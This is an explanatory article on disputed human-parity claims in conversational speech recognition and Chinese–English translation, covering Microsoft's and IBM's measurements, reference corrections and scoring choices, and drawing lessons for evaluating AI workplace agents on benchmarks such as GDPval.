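# What disputed human parity claims in speech recognition and translation teach about evaluating workplace agents

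## What a claim of human parity says and how it is tested

Human parity is the claim that an AI system performs a stated task as well as a stated group of people under stated conditions. Researchers have made such claims about board games, image labelling, speech and translation, and more recently AI companies have begun to make them about office work.

Two of the best-known claims came from Microsoft. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that their system transcribed recorded telephone calls with slightly fewer errors than professional transcribers. The error rates were 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for the professionals on Switchboard, a collection of calls in which people who have just met discuss an assigned topic.

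Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, made a similar claim about translation. Bilingual judges scored translations by the machine and by professional translators, and the difference in scores was not statistically significant. The team did not extend the claim to other languages or kinds of text.

The claim about office work is newer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported that the model's work won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons with professionals' work on GDPval, a test with tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI has since released stronger models, but their launch announcements gave no newer figure of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gave a related score as an Elo rating, which ranks models against one another as chess ratings rank players. The later announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score, according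 to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

Other researchers objected to Microsoft's results. They remeasured human performance, corrected the reference answers, used different judges and restored missing context, and some of the conclusions changed. A reader can raise each of these objections to the 84.9% figure.

### The parts of a parity claim

A parity claim has six parts, and a critic can dispute one while accepting the rest. The task material is what the system and the humans both work on. The comparators are the people whose work researchers compare with the system's, and their measured performance is the human baseline that the system has to reach. A reference is a transcript, translation or answer that the scorers treat as correct. Judges are the people or models that score or rank the outputs. The test setup covers the prompts, tools, software and limits within which the system and the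 humans work. Researchers apply a statistical rule to the scores to decide whether the system has reached parity.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, introduced the office-work test. The table sets its parts beside those of the two Microsoft claims.

| Part | Speech: Xiong and colleagues | Translation: Hassan and colleagues | Office work: Patwardhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
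| Task material | Short segments of telephone calls | Sentences from Chinese news | 220 tasks, many with files attached |
| Comparators | A vendor's professional transcribers | A vendor's translators, working without online translation engines | Experienced professionals in each occupation |
| Reference | A fixed transcript | None; judges read the Chinese source | None; judges read the request and its files |
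| Judges | None; a standard protocol for counting errors | Bilingual crowd workers | Other professionals in the same occupation |
| Test setup | Same audio segments for both sides | Sentence-by-sentence scoring | One complete request, no follow-up questions |
| Statistical rule | Lower error rate | No significant difference in scores | Share of wins and ties, with parity at about half |

Changing one part of a parity test can change the verdict on the same system. In Hassan and colleagues' evaluation, their best system averaged 69.0 out of 100 and the translators they had commissioned averaged 68.5, which counted as parity. The judges also scored the human translations into English that the test's organisers had originally published with it. Those averaged 62.1, significantly below the system.

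The test setup can matter even more. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle environments without instructions, when the test's operator ran it with standard software. EconoTimes reported that it scored 99.9% with software that carried the model's reasoning from one step to the next and compressed long conversations. The two runs also used different settings for reasoning effort, so the software may not account for the whole gap.

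### Three ways of scoring the work

Speech researchers score a transcript by its word error rate. A program lines the transcript up with the reference in the way that needs the fewest corrections. It then counts the words that the transcript adds (insertions), leaves out (deletions) or gets wrong (substitutions), and divides by the length of the reference:

word error rate = (insertions + deletions + substitutions) ÷ words in the reference

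Suppose the reference reads "she told the board that sales fell nine percent yesterday" and the system writes "she told all the board that sales fell five percent". The system inserted "all", substituted "five" for "nine" and deleted "yesterday". Three errors in ten reference words give a word error rate of 30%.

Every error has the same weight in this sum, so the harmless "all" counts as much as the wrong sales figure. The result also depends on the reference being right. If the speaker said "five" and whoever prepared the reference misheard, a correct word was counted as an error and the system's true error rate is 20%.

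That method suits speech because a recording has more or less one correct transcript, whereas a Chinese sentence has many correct English translations. A perfect translation that differs from the reference loses points, which is why Hassan and colleagues called reference-based scoring "nearly useless" for translations at or near human quality.

They used direct assessment instead, in which a judge scores one output at a time on a scale from 0 to 100. Their judges read the Chinese sentence and one English candidate, then moved a slider to show how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. Some judges are harsher than others, so the researchers converted each raw score into the number of standard deviations it fell above or below that judge's average. A 60 from someone who averages 50 counts the same as a 90 from someone who averages 80, provided the two judges' scores are equally spread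 out. The researchers also added deliberately spoiled translations and discarded the scores of judges who failed to notice them.

In direct assessment, organisers may also show the judge a reference translation instead of the source text, so the judge need not know Chinese. In an earlier evaluation that Hassan and colleagues cite, judges marked more strictly when they saw a reference than when they saw the source.

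In a pairwise comparison, a judge sees two outputs for the same task and says which is better or that they are equal. GDPval uses this method, and its headline number is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which judges rate the system's output better than or equal to the person's. The number of ties matters because a rate above 50% can suggest parity or better even when judges prefer the person's work more often than the system's. For example, if judges prefer the agent's work in 10 of 100 comparisons, prefer the professional's in 45 and call the other 45 equal, the win-or-tie rate is 55%, even though they preferred the professional's work more than four times as often as the agent's.

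Of the three methods, only word error rate always needs a reference. Direct assessment can use a reference or the source material alone. Pairwise comparison doesn't need a reference, because raters compare the system's output with a person's without assuming that the person's is correct.

### Four meanings of "human-level"

Companies and journalists tend to shorten a parity result to "human-level", which can refer to at least four claims that differ widely in scope.

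The most modest meaning of human parity is that the system matches an average worker. Xiong and colleagues used this meaning, since they set out to measure how many errors professional transcribers make in their normal work.

Matching a careful expert is harder. Xiong and colleagues note that earlier researchers, using a different set of recorded calls, compared transcribers with one another and found error rates of 4.1 to 4.5% for extremely careful work and 9.6% for quick work. Whether a system that made 6% errors on those calls outperformed people would depend on whether it was compared with the quick transcribers or the careful ones.

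A system may also be "human-level" in the sense that judges comparing finished work prefer the system's half the time. The GDPval judges often weighed structure, style, format and aesthetics as well as correctness. In the first round of results, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on aesthetics, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. A preference rate doesn't measure how bad the losses are. An assistant would win 80% of comparisons with a colleague by writing a slightly better report on four days out of five, even if the report on the fifth day was ruinous.

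The largest claim is that the system can replace the worker. OpenAI's Charter defines artificial general intelligence on a similar scale, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A test made of separate tasks can't establish such a claim by itself. OpenAI more or less conceded this in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), which says that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down. GDPval leaves out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people.

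Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tried to test models on work closer to a real job. They gave models tasks that staff at their own research organisation, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They marked the results by the standards they expect of human work, and the two leading models averaged 65%. This can't be compared with GDPval's 84.9%, because it is a score on a marking rubric and GDPval's figure is a rate of wins and ties against a person. The Epoch result suggests that the best models of October 2026 still fell well short of what one employer asks of its staff.

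An invented case shows how a system can match the average worker and still be unable to replace one. A building company employs clerks to check suppliers' invoices against its orders. It gives the clerks and an AI agent the same 200 old invoices, each with the right order attached. The clerks get 190 right on average and the agent gets 192, so the company dismisses the clerks.

In the first month, a fifth of the invoices arrive without an order number. A clerk would have called the site manager, but the agent picks the most similar order on file and is often wrong. Then a fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails new bank details. The clerks used to call the supplier on the old number before changing bank details, though nobody had written this down. The agent makes the change without calling and pays the fraudster.

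The company's arithmetic was correct, but its test used invoices that somebody had already matched to the right order. Finding that order was a good part of the clerks' job.

### What a workplace agent is, and why its work is hard to score

A workplace agent is an AI system that uses tools and files to carry out a multi-step work task, decides many of the steps itself, and delivers a result such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal memo. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as able to plan, use tools, check its work and keep going when the request is messy. OpenAI says the model's successor can turn material from documents, Slack and Google Drive into files that are ready to share. Mercor works with professionals to build a family of tests called the *APEX Benchmarks*. One of these tests gives agents multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, to complete with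 Google's office software.

Such work has many acceptable results. Two analysts who value the same company may build different spreadsheets and reach different but defensible figures, so a program has no single reference to count errors against. Somebody has to read and judge the work, and even people in the same trade disagree. The expert judges in GDPval agreed with one another 71% of the time.

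GDPval tasks are also long, taking a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took a judge more than an hour. The researchers collected nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 across 220 tasks, which is about a year of full-time work for one person. A program can calculate a word error rate almost instantly. The time needed for grading probably helps explain why so many benchmarks keep to tasks that are easy to grade. Hong and colleagues count this choice of tasks among the reasons that benchmark scores exceed AI's performance in real work.

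Tools and files also make agents harder to evaluate. A task in the full GDPval set may come with as many as 38 reference files, and a judge who looks only at the finished slides can easily miss a number that the agent took from the wrong file. The agent's result also depends on its instructions and software, not only on the model. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave the same GPT-5 model a general prompt to check its deliverables and look at its pages as images, judges' preference for its work rose by five percentage points.

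An agent that operates software also takes actions while producing its result. It might overwrite a shared spreadsheet or email the wrong client and still hand in a faultless memo. A judge who receives only the memo can't detect these mistakes.

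## How the human error rate on Switchboard was measured and disputed

For almost twenty years, researchers who needed a human error rate for telephone conversations usually cited 4%. The figure came from *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997), which compared people with machines on six collections of recordings, ranging from spoken digits to Switchboard calls. It reported error rates on Switchboard of 4% for people and 43% for a good machine.

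Xiong and colleagues noticed that Lippmann's source for the 4% was a "personal communication". Lippmann wrote that court reporters and temporary employees typed the transcripts, and that linguists and speech scientists then validated more than 14,000 of the words. They listened repeatedly to both sides of each call, examined the sound waves and voted on the difficult passages. But Lippmann didn't report how many transcribers took part, how long they worked or how much they differed, and readers had no publication to check.

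In 1997 the exact human error rate hardly mattered, because a machine with a 43% error rate was far behind people whether their true rate was 3% or 8%. By 2016 the best machines had error rates of about 6%, so a difference of one or two points in the human figure decided whether they had caught up.

A better-documented estimate came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation at the University of Pennsylvania that prepares speech collections for researchers. Its staff produced two careful transcripts of 36 telephone calls from a 2003 test set. Cieri (2006) reported in *What is Quality?* that the two differed by 4.1% or 4.5%, depending on which was the reference. A commercial service's transcript differed from the careful ones by 6.3 to 6.6%, and a quick transcript by the consortium differed from them by 6.2 to 6.5%.

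Glenn, Strassel and colleagues (2010) also found, in *Transcription Methods for Consistency, Volume and Efficiency*, that careful transcribers agree with one another more than quick ones do. Xiong and colleagues cite 9.6% for the consortium's quick transcription, which is well above Cieri's figure. The two figures may measure different things, since Cieri compared a quick transcript with careful ones and the 9.6% may be the disagreement between two quick ones.

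All of these rates measure disagreement, which isn't quite the same as error. Zayats, Tran and colleagues (2019) note in *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* that 95% of the differences between the consortium's careful transcripts were "judgment calls". These involved contractions, fast or unclear speech, and places where speakers hesitated or corrected themselves. The disagreement of around 4% between careful transcribers is therefore mostly about speech that has no clearly correct transcription.

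Careful transcription also took 35 to 50 hours of labour for each hour of audio, according to Cieri. That was too much for a US defence research programme that needed 2,000 hours of transcribed speech, so the programme bought quicker transcripts, and researchers later trained their systems on them. The programme's target for machines in 2007 was an error rate of 5.6%, which the commercial service in Cieri's comparison would have missed.

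### Microsoft's measurement

Microsoft already sent recordings to a large transcription company every week, in batches of dozens of hours. One week, Xiong and colleagues added the test calls to the work list "without further comment". The transcribers didn't know anyone would compare their work with a machine's, so they had no reason to take special care.

The calls came from a test that the US standards agency NIST ran in 2000. Half of the material was Switchboard calls between strangers, and the rest came from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives on any topic they liked.

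One transcriber typed each recording from scratch, and a second listened to it and corrected the text. They heard the same audio segments the machine was given, which were short sentences or fragments from one side of the call. This made the work easier because the two speakers were clearly separated, but also harder because a transcriber who heard an answer couldn't hear the question before it.

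Stolcke and Droppo, who had both worked on the original measurement, later discussed this choice in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (2017). Their system didn't use context from other segments either, so the conditions were equal in that sense, but they accepted that withholding it deprived people of a potential advantage.

People had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while the machine's rates were 5.8% and 11.0%. Xiong and colleagues concluded that citing a single human error rate was inappropriate, since the same transcription service's error rate was almost twice as high on CallHome.

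The machine's lead on the Switchboard half was 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 of roughly 21,400 words. Because both error rates are rounded, the real gap could be anything from almost nothing to about 43 words. In the same paper's breakdown of errors by type, the machine's total is 5.9%, the same as the people's.

Small scoring decisions could easily have changed the error count by 21 words. On Switchboard, the machine wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" 29 times where the speaker had only hesitated with an "uh" or "um", a mistake the human transcribers made four times. "Uh-huh" invites the other person to go on, while "uh" keeps the speaker's own turn. Xiong and colleagues suspected that the machine had learned the confusion from quickly made transcripts that treated the two inconsistently.

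Stolcke and Droppo also disclosed that their team had edited the human transcripts to remove systematic mismatches with the reference, such as differences in how words were written. They had found the right edits partly by trial and error, and they described the editing as effectively "cheating" on the transcribers' behalf. People had also prepared the reference, as *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) points out, so some of the errors counted against the transcribers and the machine may be mistakes in the reference.

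Microsoft's figures are good evidence that the machine was about as accurate as this particular service, but not that it was more accurate. Stolcke and Droppo themselves found no statistically significant difference between the two, which doesn't show that they were equal.

### IBM's measurement

Researchers at IBM thought the 5.9% human error rate looked high compared with the older figure of 4%, so they measured human performance again on the same calls (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017, *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*).

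IBM used its preferred transcription provider, Appen. Three transcribers worked independently, and a fourth, more senior transcriber checked each transcript. All four were native speakers of US English chosen for their good work on earlier projects. They also studied the Linguistic Data Consortium's rules for things like hyphens, contractions and partial words, which the people who wrote the reference transcripts had followed.

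The three transcribers each listened to the recordings three or four times and took 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio. The test has 3.7 hours of calls, so each spent roughly 44 to 52 hours on it. The checker listened once or twice more.

The transcribers could also listen to entire conversations. Saon and colleagues didn't mention this important fact about the new human baseline in their paper. Stolcke and Droppo learned it from them and cited it as a "personal communication", the same kind of source as for the old 4% figure.

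The table gives the error rates that Saon and colleagues published, in percent.

| Transcriber | Switchboard, before checking | Switchboard, after checking | CallHome, before checking | CallHome, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, both lower than Microsoft's. Saon and colleagues compared it with Transcriber 2's checked transcripts, which had error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%, and concluded that machines hadn't reached human parity. They thought parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome.

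On CallHome, every transcriber made fewer errors than either company's system, even Transcriber 1 before any checking. On Switchboard, the result depends on the transcriber. IBM's system made fewer errors than Transcriber 1, even after the checker's corrections, and fewer than Transcriber 3 before corrections. Microsoft's system, with an error rate of 5.8%, beat only Transcriber 1's unchecked work.

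IBM scored all three transcribers on the test itself and used the best, Transcriber 2, as the human benchmark. This favours the human side, just as reporting only the best of three versions of a machine would favour the machine. After checking, the three transcribers' average error rate was 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome. Using the best transcriber instead of the average therefore lowered the human error rate on Switchboard by 0.2 points, twice the lead that Microsoft had reported for its machine.

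Transcriber 2 was probably more skilled than the other two, not just lucky, because the three ranked in the same order on both sets of calls, before and after checking. IBM also published all the scores, so readers can choose a different comparison. But the best of three hand-picked transcribers is a much higher standard than the typical professional.

It is less clear why IBM's human figure was so much lower than Microsoft's on CallHome (6.8% against 11.3%) when the two were fairly close on Switchboard. The check by a fourth person can't be the main reason, because it removed at most 0.9 points and Microsoft's service also had a second listener. The two experiments differed in how they selected and briefed transcribers, how many times the transcribers listened and how much context they had, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

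Stolcke and Droppo suggested that access to the whole conversation could explain the lower figure. That seems plausible, since friends and relatives mention people and events without explaining them, and a transcriber can get used to a voice over several minutes.

Saon and colleagues found that most of the difference came from omitted words. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left out "I" 20 times and "and" 18 times. The name "Bentsy" comes up repeatedly in the CallHome recordings. Microsoft's transcribers wrote it as "Bensi" seven times, and IBM's best transcriber, even with more care and context, wrote "Benji" ten times.

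### How hard the people should try

Stolcke and Droppo agreed that IBM had made a much more thorough effort to find the limits of human accuracy. They replied that Microsoft had only tried to measure the accuracy of ordinary high-volume commercial transcription.

Stolcke and Droppo said that even IBM's transcribers could have done better if IBM had hired more of them or let them discuss the passages on which they disagreed. They asked where researchers should "draw the line on human effort".

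In one test described in Lippmann's review, individual listeners had an error rate of 1.9% on business news read aloud, but a majority vote among three listeners lowered it to 0.5%. Both are human error rates, and a machine with a 1% error rate would have been more accurate than the typical listener but less accurate than the majority vote.

How much effort the human transcribers should make depends on what the comparison is for. A company that buys bulk transcription wants to know if a machine can match the service it already pays for. Microsoft's method suits this buyer better than IBM's because its transcribers did their normal work without knowing about the test. A court that needs an exact record might pay for the kind of work Appen did, and by that standard the machines of 2017 were still behind, especially on informal calls.

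Microsoft's reply was reasonable, but in it the company defended a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. A reader who sees "human parity" won't think of a commercial transcription service working through its weekly batch.

Microsoft's team reported the same error rates but narrowed its claim when it published the work in a journal. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2017) replaced "Achieving" in the original title with "Toward". The abstract changed "the human error rate" to "a human error rate" for "commercial bulk transcription". The earlier version said the system had reached parity, while the journal version says that speech engines are "approximating human parity" if they have enough matching training data.

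### Speakers the machine had heard before

IBM's other objection was to the machine's score. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard half of the test, 36 also appear in the recordings researchers use to train their systems, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues said their acoustic models were very good at memorising speech patterns from training. A system might therefore do worse on voices it wasn't trained on.

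They considered about 8%, their system's average over six test sets, a more realistic error rate. We can't tell from that average whether the system made more errors than people, because IBM had measured people on only two of the six sets, and the calls in the other four might be harder for everyone.

IBM's system had an error rate of 8.0% on the full 2003 test set, while the Linguistic Data Consortium's two careful transcripts of 36 calls from that set differed by 4.1 to 4.5%. This suggests that the system still made more errors than careful human transcribers, but the comparison is rough because the system's score also covers other calls.

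Stolcke and Droppo tested IBM's objection by separating the 36 speakers who were in the training data from the four who weren't. The machine averaged 5.9% errors on the 36 and 7.5% on the four. The human transcribers, who had never trained on any of these voices, averaged 6.0% and 7.7% on the same two groups. Both error rates were a little over a quarter higher for the four speakers, so the most likely explanation is that those speakers were harder to understand, not that the machine benefited from having trained on the others.

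Four speakers are a very small sample, however. The averages and correlations that Stolcke and Droppo published suggest that the gap between machine and human error rates varied by more than 2.5 points from one speaker to the next. An average over four speakers therefore has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so familiar voices could have lowered the machine's error rate by a full point without this test detecting it.

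Repeated speakers probably don't explain the whole result, because IBM raised that problem only for Switchboard, and Microsoft's system also matched the transcription service on CallHome. They are still a serious flaw in the Switchboard test. Microsoft's researchers attributed the flaw to an oversight by the people who chose the recordings.

### Similar totals, different errors

Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021) rescored Microsoft's human and machine transcripts in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*. They found error rates of 6.9% for the machine and 7.0% for the people on Switchboard, and 12.9% and 14.0% respectively on CallHome.

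Mansfield and colleagues couldn't reproduce Microsoft's original word totals because Microsoft hadn't described in detail how it cleaned up the text. For instance, they counted a contraction such as "don't" as one word but believed Microsoft had split contractions in two. Their Switchboard reference had 20,200 words, compared with 21,400 in Microsoft's.

These choices raised both Switchboard error rates by 1.1 points, eleven times the original gap between them, and widened the machine's lead on CallHome from 0.3 to 1.1 points. The machine was still slightly ahead on both sets, but the example shows why both sides need the same scoring program. Comparing the machine's new 6.9% on Switchboard with the people's old 5.9% would show a one-point human advantage caused only by the change in scoring.

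The more interesting difference was in the kinds of error. Xiong and colleagues had already published a breakdown, in percent of the reference words:

| Calls and transcriber | Wrong word | Word left out | Word added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, machine | 3.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Switchboard, people | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| CallHome, machine | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| CallHome, people | 4.1 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

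On CallHome, the machine wrote the wrong word about twice as often as it left one out, while the human transcribers did nearly the opposite. Mansfield and colleagues confirmed on both sets that people omit more words and the machine misrecognises more, and the differences were far too large to be due to chance.

People most often left out common function words such as "I" and "and". Relative to how often speakers use each word, though, people made the most errors on small conversational words such as "um", "oh" and "uh-huh". They left out 8% of these on Switchboard and more than 13% on CallHome. The machine caught more of them but was more likely than people to misrecognise content words, by 80% on CallHome. In one case it turned "jazzercise" into "jazz exercise".

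Mansfield and colleagues thought transcribers might skip sounds they can't make out to save effort. Xiong and colleagues had suggested that people avoid writing down what they aren't sure of, or that commercial transcribers have to work fast. IBM's best transcriber omitted far fewer words on CallHome than Microsoft's did, which fits the idea that effort matters. The omissions may therefore come partly from bulk transcription rather than from human hearing.

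Which errors are worse depends on the use. Someone reading meeting minutes doesn't need an "uh-huh", but a wrong noun can change what a colleague seems to have promised. A voice assistant has to notice the "uh-huh" to know it should keep talking. Mansfield and colleagues argued that such systems may need a lower word error rate than human transcribers to converse as well as people, because listeners use these small words even when transcribers leave them out.

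Stolcke and Droppo had stressed how similar the human and machine transcripts were, with the same short words among the most frequent errors in both. Mansfield and colleagues objected that words like "and" and "is" are so common in English that they would appear in almost any list of errors, and that some entries were based on as few as four cases.

Stolcke and Droppo had better evidence in the error rates for individual speakers. Speakers who were hard for the machine also tended to be hard for people, with correlations of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the machine did extremely badly on two CallHome speakers, with error rates of 37.5% and 64.7%. Both were secondary speakers sharing one end of the line with somebody else, and the system treated each end as a single speaker. They said little, so these failures barely affected the average.

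Stolcke and Droppo also ran an informal version of the Turing test on the exhibition floor of a 2017 speech conference. Visitors saw the reference transcript of an utterance beside the human and machine transcripts, at least one of which had an error, and guessed which of the two was human. They were right in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which isn't significantly better than chance.

The visitors mostly knew something about speech processing, and the researchers had told them about the machine's trouble with "uh" and "uh-huh". But they couldn't listen to the recordings because of technical problems with the playback. With so few guesses, a true success rate of up to about 58% would also fit the result. The visitors also judged one utterance at a time, whereas a tendency to omit or mishear words shows up over hundreds of lines. They could therefore fail to tell the transcripts apart even though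 Mansfield and colleagues later found clear differences between them.

### What to publish with a human baseline

Researchers who publish a human error rate should say who the people were and how they were selected, including whether anyone picked them by their scores on the test. They should also report what the people could hear, how often they listened, how long they worked, whether somebody checked the results, and whether the people knew their work would be compared with a machine's. The same details matter when companies compare professionals' work with that of AI agents.

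A range describes the human error rate better than a single figure. On these calls, professional transcribers had error rates of 5.1 to 6.1% on Switchboard and 6.8 to 11.3% on CallHome. Both low figures come from the best of three selected transcribers, who had access to whole conversations and whose work was reviewed by a checker. The high figure on Switchboard comes from another of those three before checking, and the high figure on CallHome comes from a commercial service that heard only short segments.

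Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome. Both fall within the corresponding ranges, though the CallHome rate is close to the top. Its developers could fairly have claimed that it was about as accurate as an ordinary transcription service and less accurate than careful professionals who could hear the whole call.

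## Checking the reference answers

Microsoft and IBM scored human transcribers and machines against the Switchboard reference transcript. A mistake in that reference counts against any transcriber or machine that got the word right, and it can also hide how much two transcribers differ.

Suppose one transcriber gets 2% of the words wrong and another gets 3% wrong. The reference is wrong on a further 3% of the words, all of which both transcribers got right. Their measured error rates are then 5% and 6%. The weaker transcriber makes 50% more mistakes than the stronger one, but its measured error rate is only 20% higher.

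The gap is still one percentage point, but a reader who sees 5% and 6% is more likely to call the two equal. Reference errors also distort the results more as machines improve, since three points of them make up more than half of a measured 5%. Faulty references are even more common in translation. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that between 18.6% and 86.7% of human reference segments contained an error, depending on the language pair.

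*asr_eval* (2026), a paper on tools for scoring speech recognition, points out that random reference errors raise everybody's error rate but don't usually change the ranking. The ranking can change when one transcriber makes the same mistakes as the reference. Suppose one of the weaker transcriber's three errors per hundred words is also in the reference. The scoring program doesn't count that error, and it would have counted the correct word as an error. The weaker transcriber's measured error rate therefore falls from 6% to 4%, below the more accurate transcriber's 5%.

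A model can learn the transcription conventions used in the reference answers if its training data was labelled in the same way. *asr_eval* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on a collection of Russian recordings. Its error rate on the collection's own test seemed to improve by around 3%, but the improvement disappeared when the researchers scored it on 500 samples they had carefully relabelled to allow several correct spellings. Apparently the model had mainly learned the labellers' conventions, including their spelling of a common swear word.

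Sometimes two differing transcripts are both correct, but the reference follows the conventions of only one. A person who stutters may say "I I want to uhm go", and a transcriber can write down every sound or only the intended sentence. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognisers on stuttered speech against both kinds of reference. One of NVIDIA's models came first against the word-for-word reference, with an error rate of 17.2%, and fifth against the cleaned-up one, with 27.4%. A speech therapist needs the word-for-word version, while somebody dictating an article wants the cleaned-up one.

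Gref, Matthiesen and colleagues (2022) observed in *Human and Automatic Speech Recognition Performance on German Oral History Interviews* that people often write what they understood and correct slips of the tongue without noticing. Speech recognisers usually reproduce the slips. A word-for-word reference therefore tends to favour the machine, and tidying the reference tends to shift the advantage to people.

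### The corrected Switchboard transcripts

Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to check the Switchboard references. The linguist could consult transcripts from four human transcription services but not any machine output.

Most of the changes undid edits made by a script that comes with the test. When the script converts the original transcripts into the scoring program's format, it expands every contraction, so "I'm" becomes "I am" regardless of what the speaker said. The linguist listened to each case and wrote down the form the speaker had used, or the contraction if it was impossible to tell.

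Faria and colleagues then also changed the scoring. The official rules expanded contractions in both transcripts, so one misheard "I'm" could count as two errors. The new rules count one or two as appropriate. The researchers stopped penalising missing "uh-huhs", because Google's system never writes them. They also removed hesitations such as "um" from the machines' transcripts; the official rules can penalise a machine for including these but not for omitting them.

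The table gives error rates in percent. The first column uses the old references with the most recent official scoring rules.

| Transcriber | Old references | Corrected references | Corrected references and changed scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM research system | 4.39 | 2.72 | 2.30 |
| Microsoft commercial system | 7.95 | 6.08 | 4.50 |
| Amazon commercial system | 8.05 | 5.65 | 5.01 |
| Google commercial system | 10.86 | 8.65 | 6.42 |
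| TranscribeMe (people) | Not published | Not published | 4.33 |
| Rev.com (people) | Not published | Not published | 4.84 |

The corrected references lowered the error rates of all six systems in the study by 1.7 to 2.4 percentage points. As in the invented example, the relative gaps mostly widened. Amazon's system made 83% more errors than IBM's under the old references and 108% more under the corrected ones. Microsoft's system was slightly ahead of Amazon's before the corrections, behind it afterwards, and ahead again once missing "uh-huhs" no longer counted as errors.

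After all the changes, IBM's system made about half as many errors as the better of the two human services. The gap is about 400 words in a test of roughly 20,000, whereas Microsoft's machine had led by about 21 words in 2016. The linguist's method can't easily explain this gap, because the linguist consulted human transcripts but no machine ones, which would favour the people if anything.

Faria and colleagues also measured precision, the share of the words in a transcript that are correct, which ignores omissions. IBM's system had a precision of 98.1%, and the two human services had 97.5% and 97.3%, so the machine's lead doesn't come only from words that people left out.

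IBM's system received the start and end time of every utterance, which a real recording doesn't come with. Having these times lowered the other machines' error rates by at most 1.3 points, so IBM's system would probably have stayed ahead without them. More seriously, IBM's researchers had adjusted the system's settings on the test itself, and most of the test's speakers also appear in the system's training data, so its lead on new calls could be much smaller.

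By 2022, one research system was ahead of two commercial human transcription services on this test. Microsoft's commercial system fell between the two services, and Amazon's and Google's were behind both. Two other human services had error rates of 11.7% and 13.0%, but they didn't label the speakers, so the researchers had to score them against a merged transcript that could put overlapping speech in the wrong order.

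No one rescored the work of the careful transcribers IBM used in 2017, the best of whom had an error rate of 5.1% under the old references. If the corrections had helped that person as much as they helped the machines, the figure would be around 3%, and the scoring changes might have lowered it further. The machine's lead over careful transcribers is therefore uncertain. The study also didn't cover the CallHome half of the test, where those transcribers were furthest ahead.

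### People and machines on harder speech

More recent studies compare people and machines on noisy recordings, unusual voices and other languages, and neither side wins them all.

de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe English sentences. With background noise, the listeners got 85.6% of the words right and the two best recognisers got 94 to 95%. The listeners could pause and replay the recordings. Even without noise they got 95.1% right, and the best recognisers 98.1%. This is good evidence that machines now beat ordinary listeners on read English in noise, though professional transcribers might have done better.

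Aldholmi (2026), in *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, tested how well people and Whisper recognized Arabic sentences over the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. When the noise was much louder than the speech, sighted students with normal hearing got 60% of the words right and Whisper got 55%. Blind listeners got 85%, and hearing-impaired listeners without their hearing aids got 25%.

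But some of these figures must be wrong. At the same noise level, the paper gives Whisper error rates of 25% on commands and 20% on questions, which can't average to the 45% it gives for all sentences. Averaging the separate figures would put Whisper slightly ahead of the sighted students. With either overall figure, the blind listeners do much better than Whisper and the hearing-impaired listeners do much worse. Whether a machine has "human-level" hearing in noise therefore depends heavily on which people it is compared with.

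People did better than Whisper at transcribing American religious radio. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings*, Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues (2026) found that a version of Whisper had an error rate of 5.14% on 599 clips. On 100 of those clips, a second human transcriber differed from the reference by 2.57%. Whisper's error rate was higher on segments with callers (7.55%) and on poor recordings (7.30%).

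Bestvater and colleagues call the gap between people and the machine modest, but errors in the reference transcript probably hide part of it. The 2.57% error rate measured for people includes mistakes by the transcriber whose work served as the reference. If both people made the same number of mistakes and the machine repeated none of those in the reference, the true error rates are about 1.3% for people and 3.9% for the machine. The machine would then make three times as many errors as people, while the measured rates show twice as many.

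Better systems were already available, though. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, corrected the references in two public speech collections and added recordings of its own. The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis' updated speech-to-text benchmark* gives error rates of 2.3% for the best system and 4.2% for a model closely related to the Whisper model used on the radio clips. A similar improvement would remove most of the gap on religious radio. Without a human baseline, the 2.3% can't show whether the best system has reached parity.

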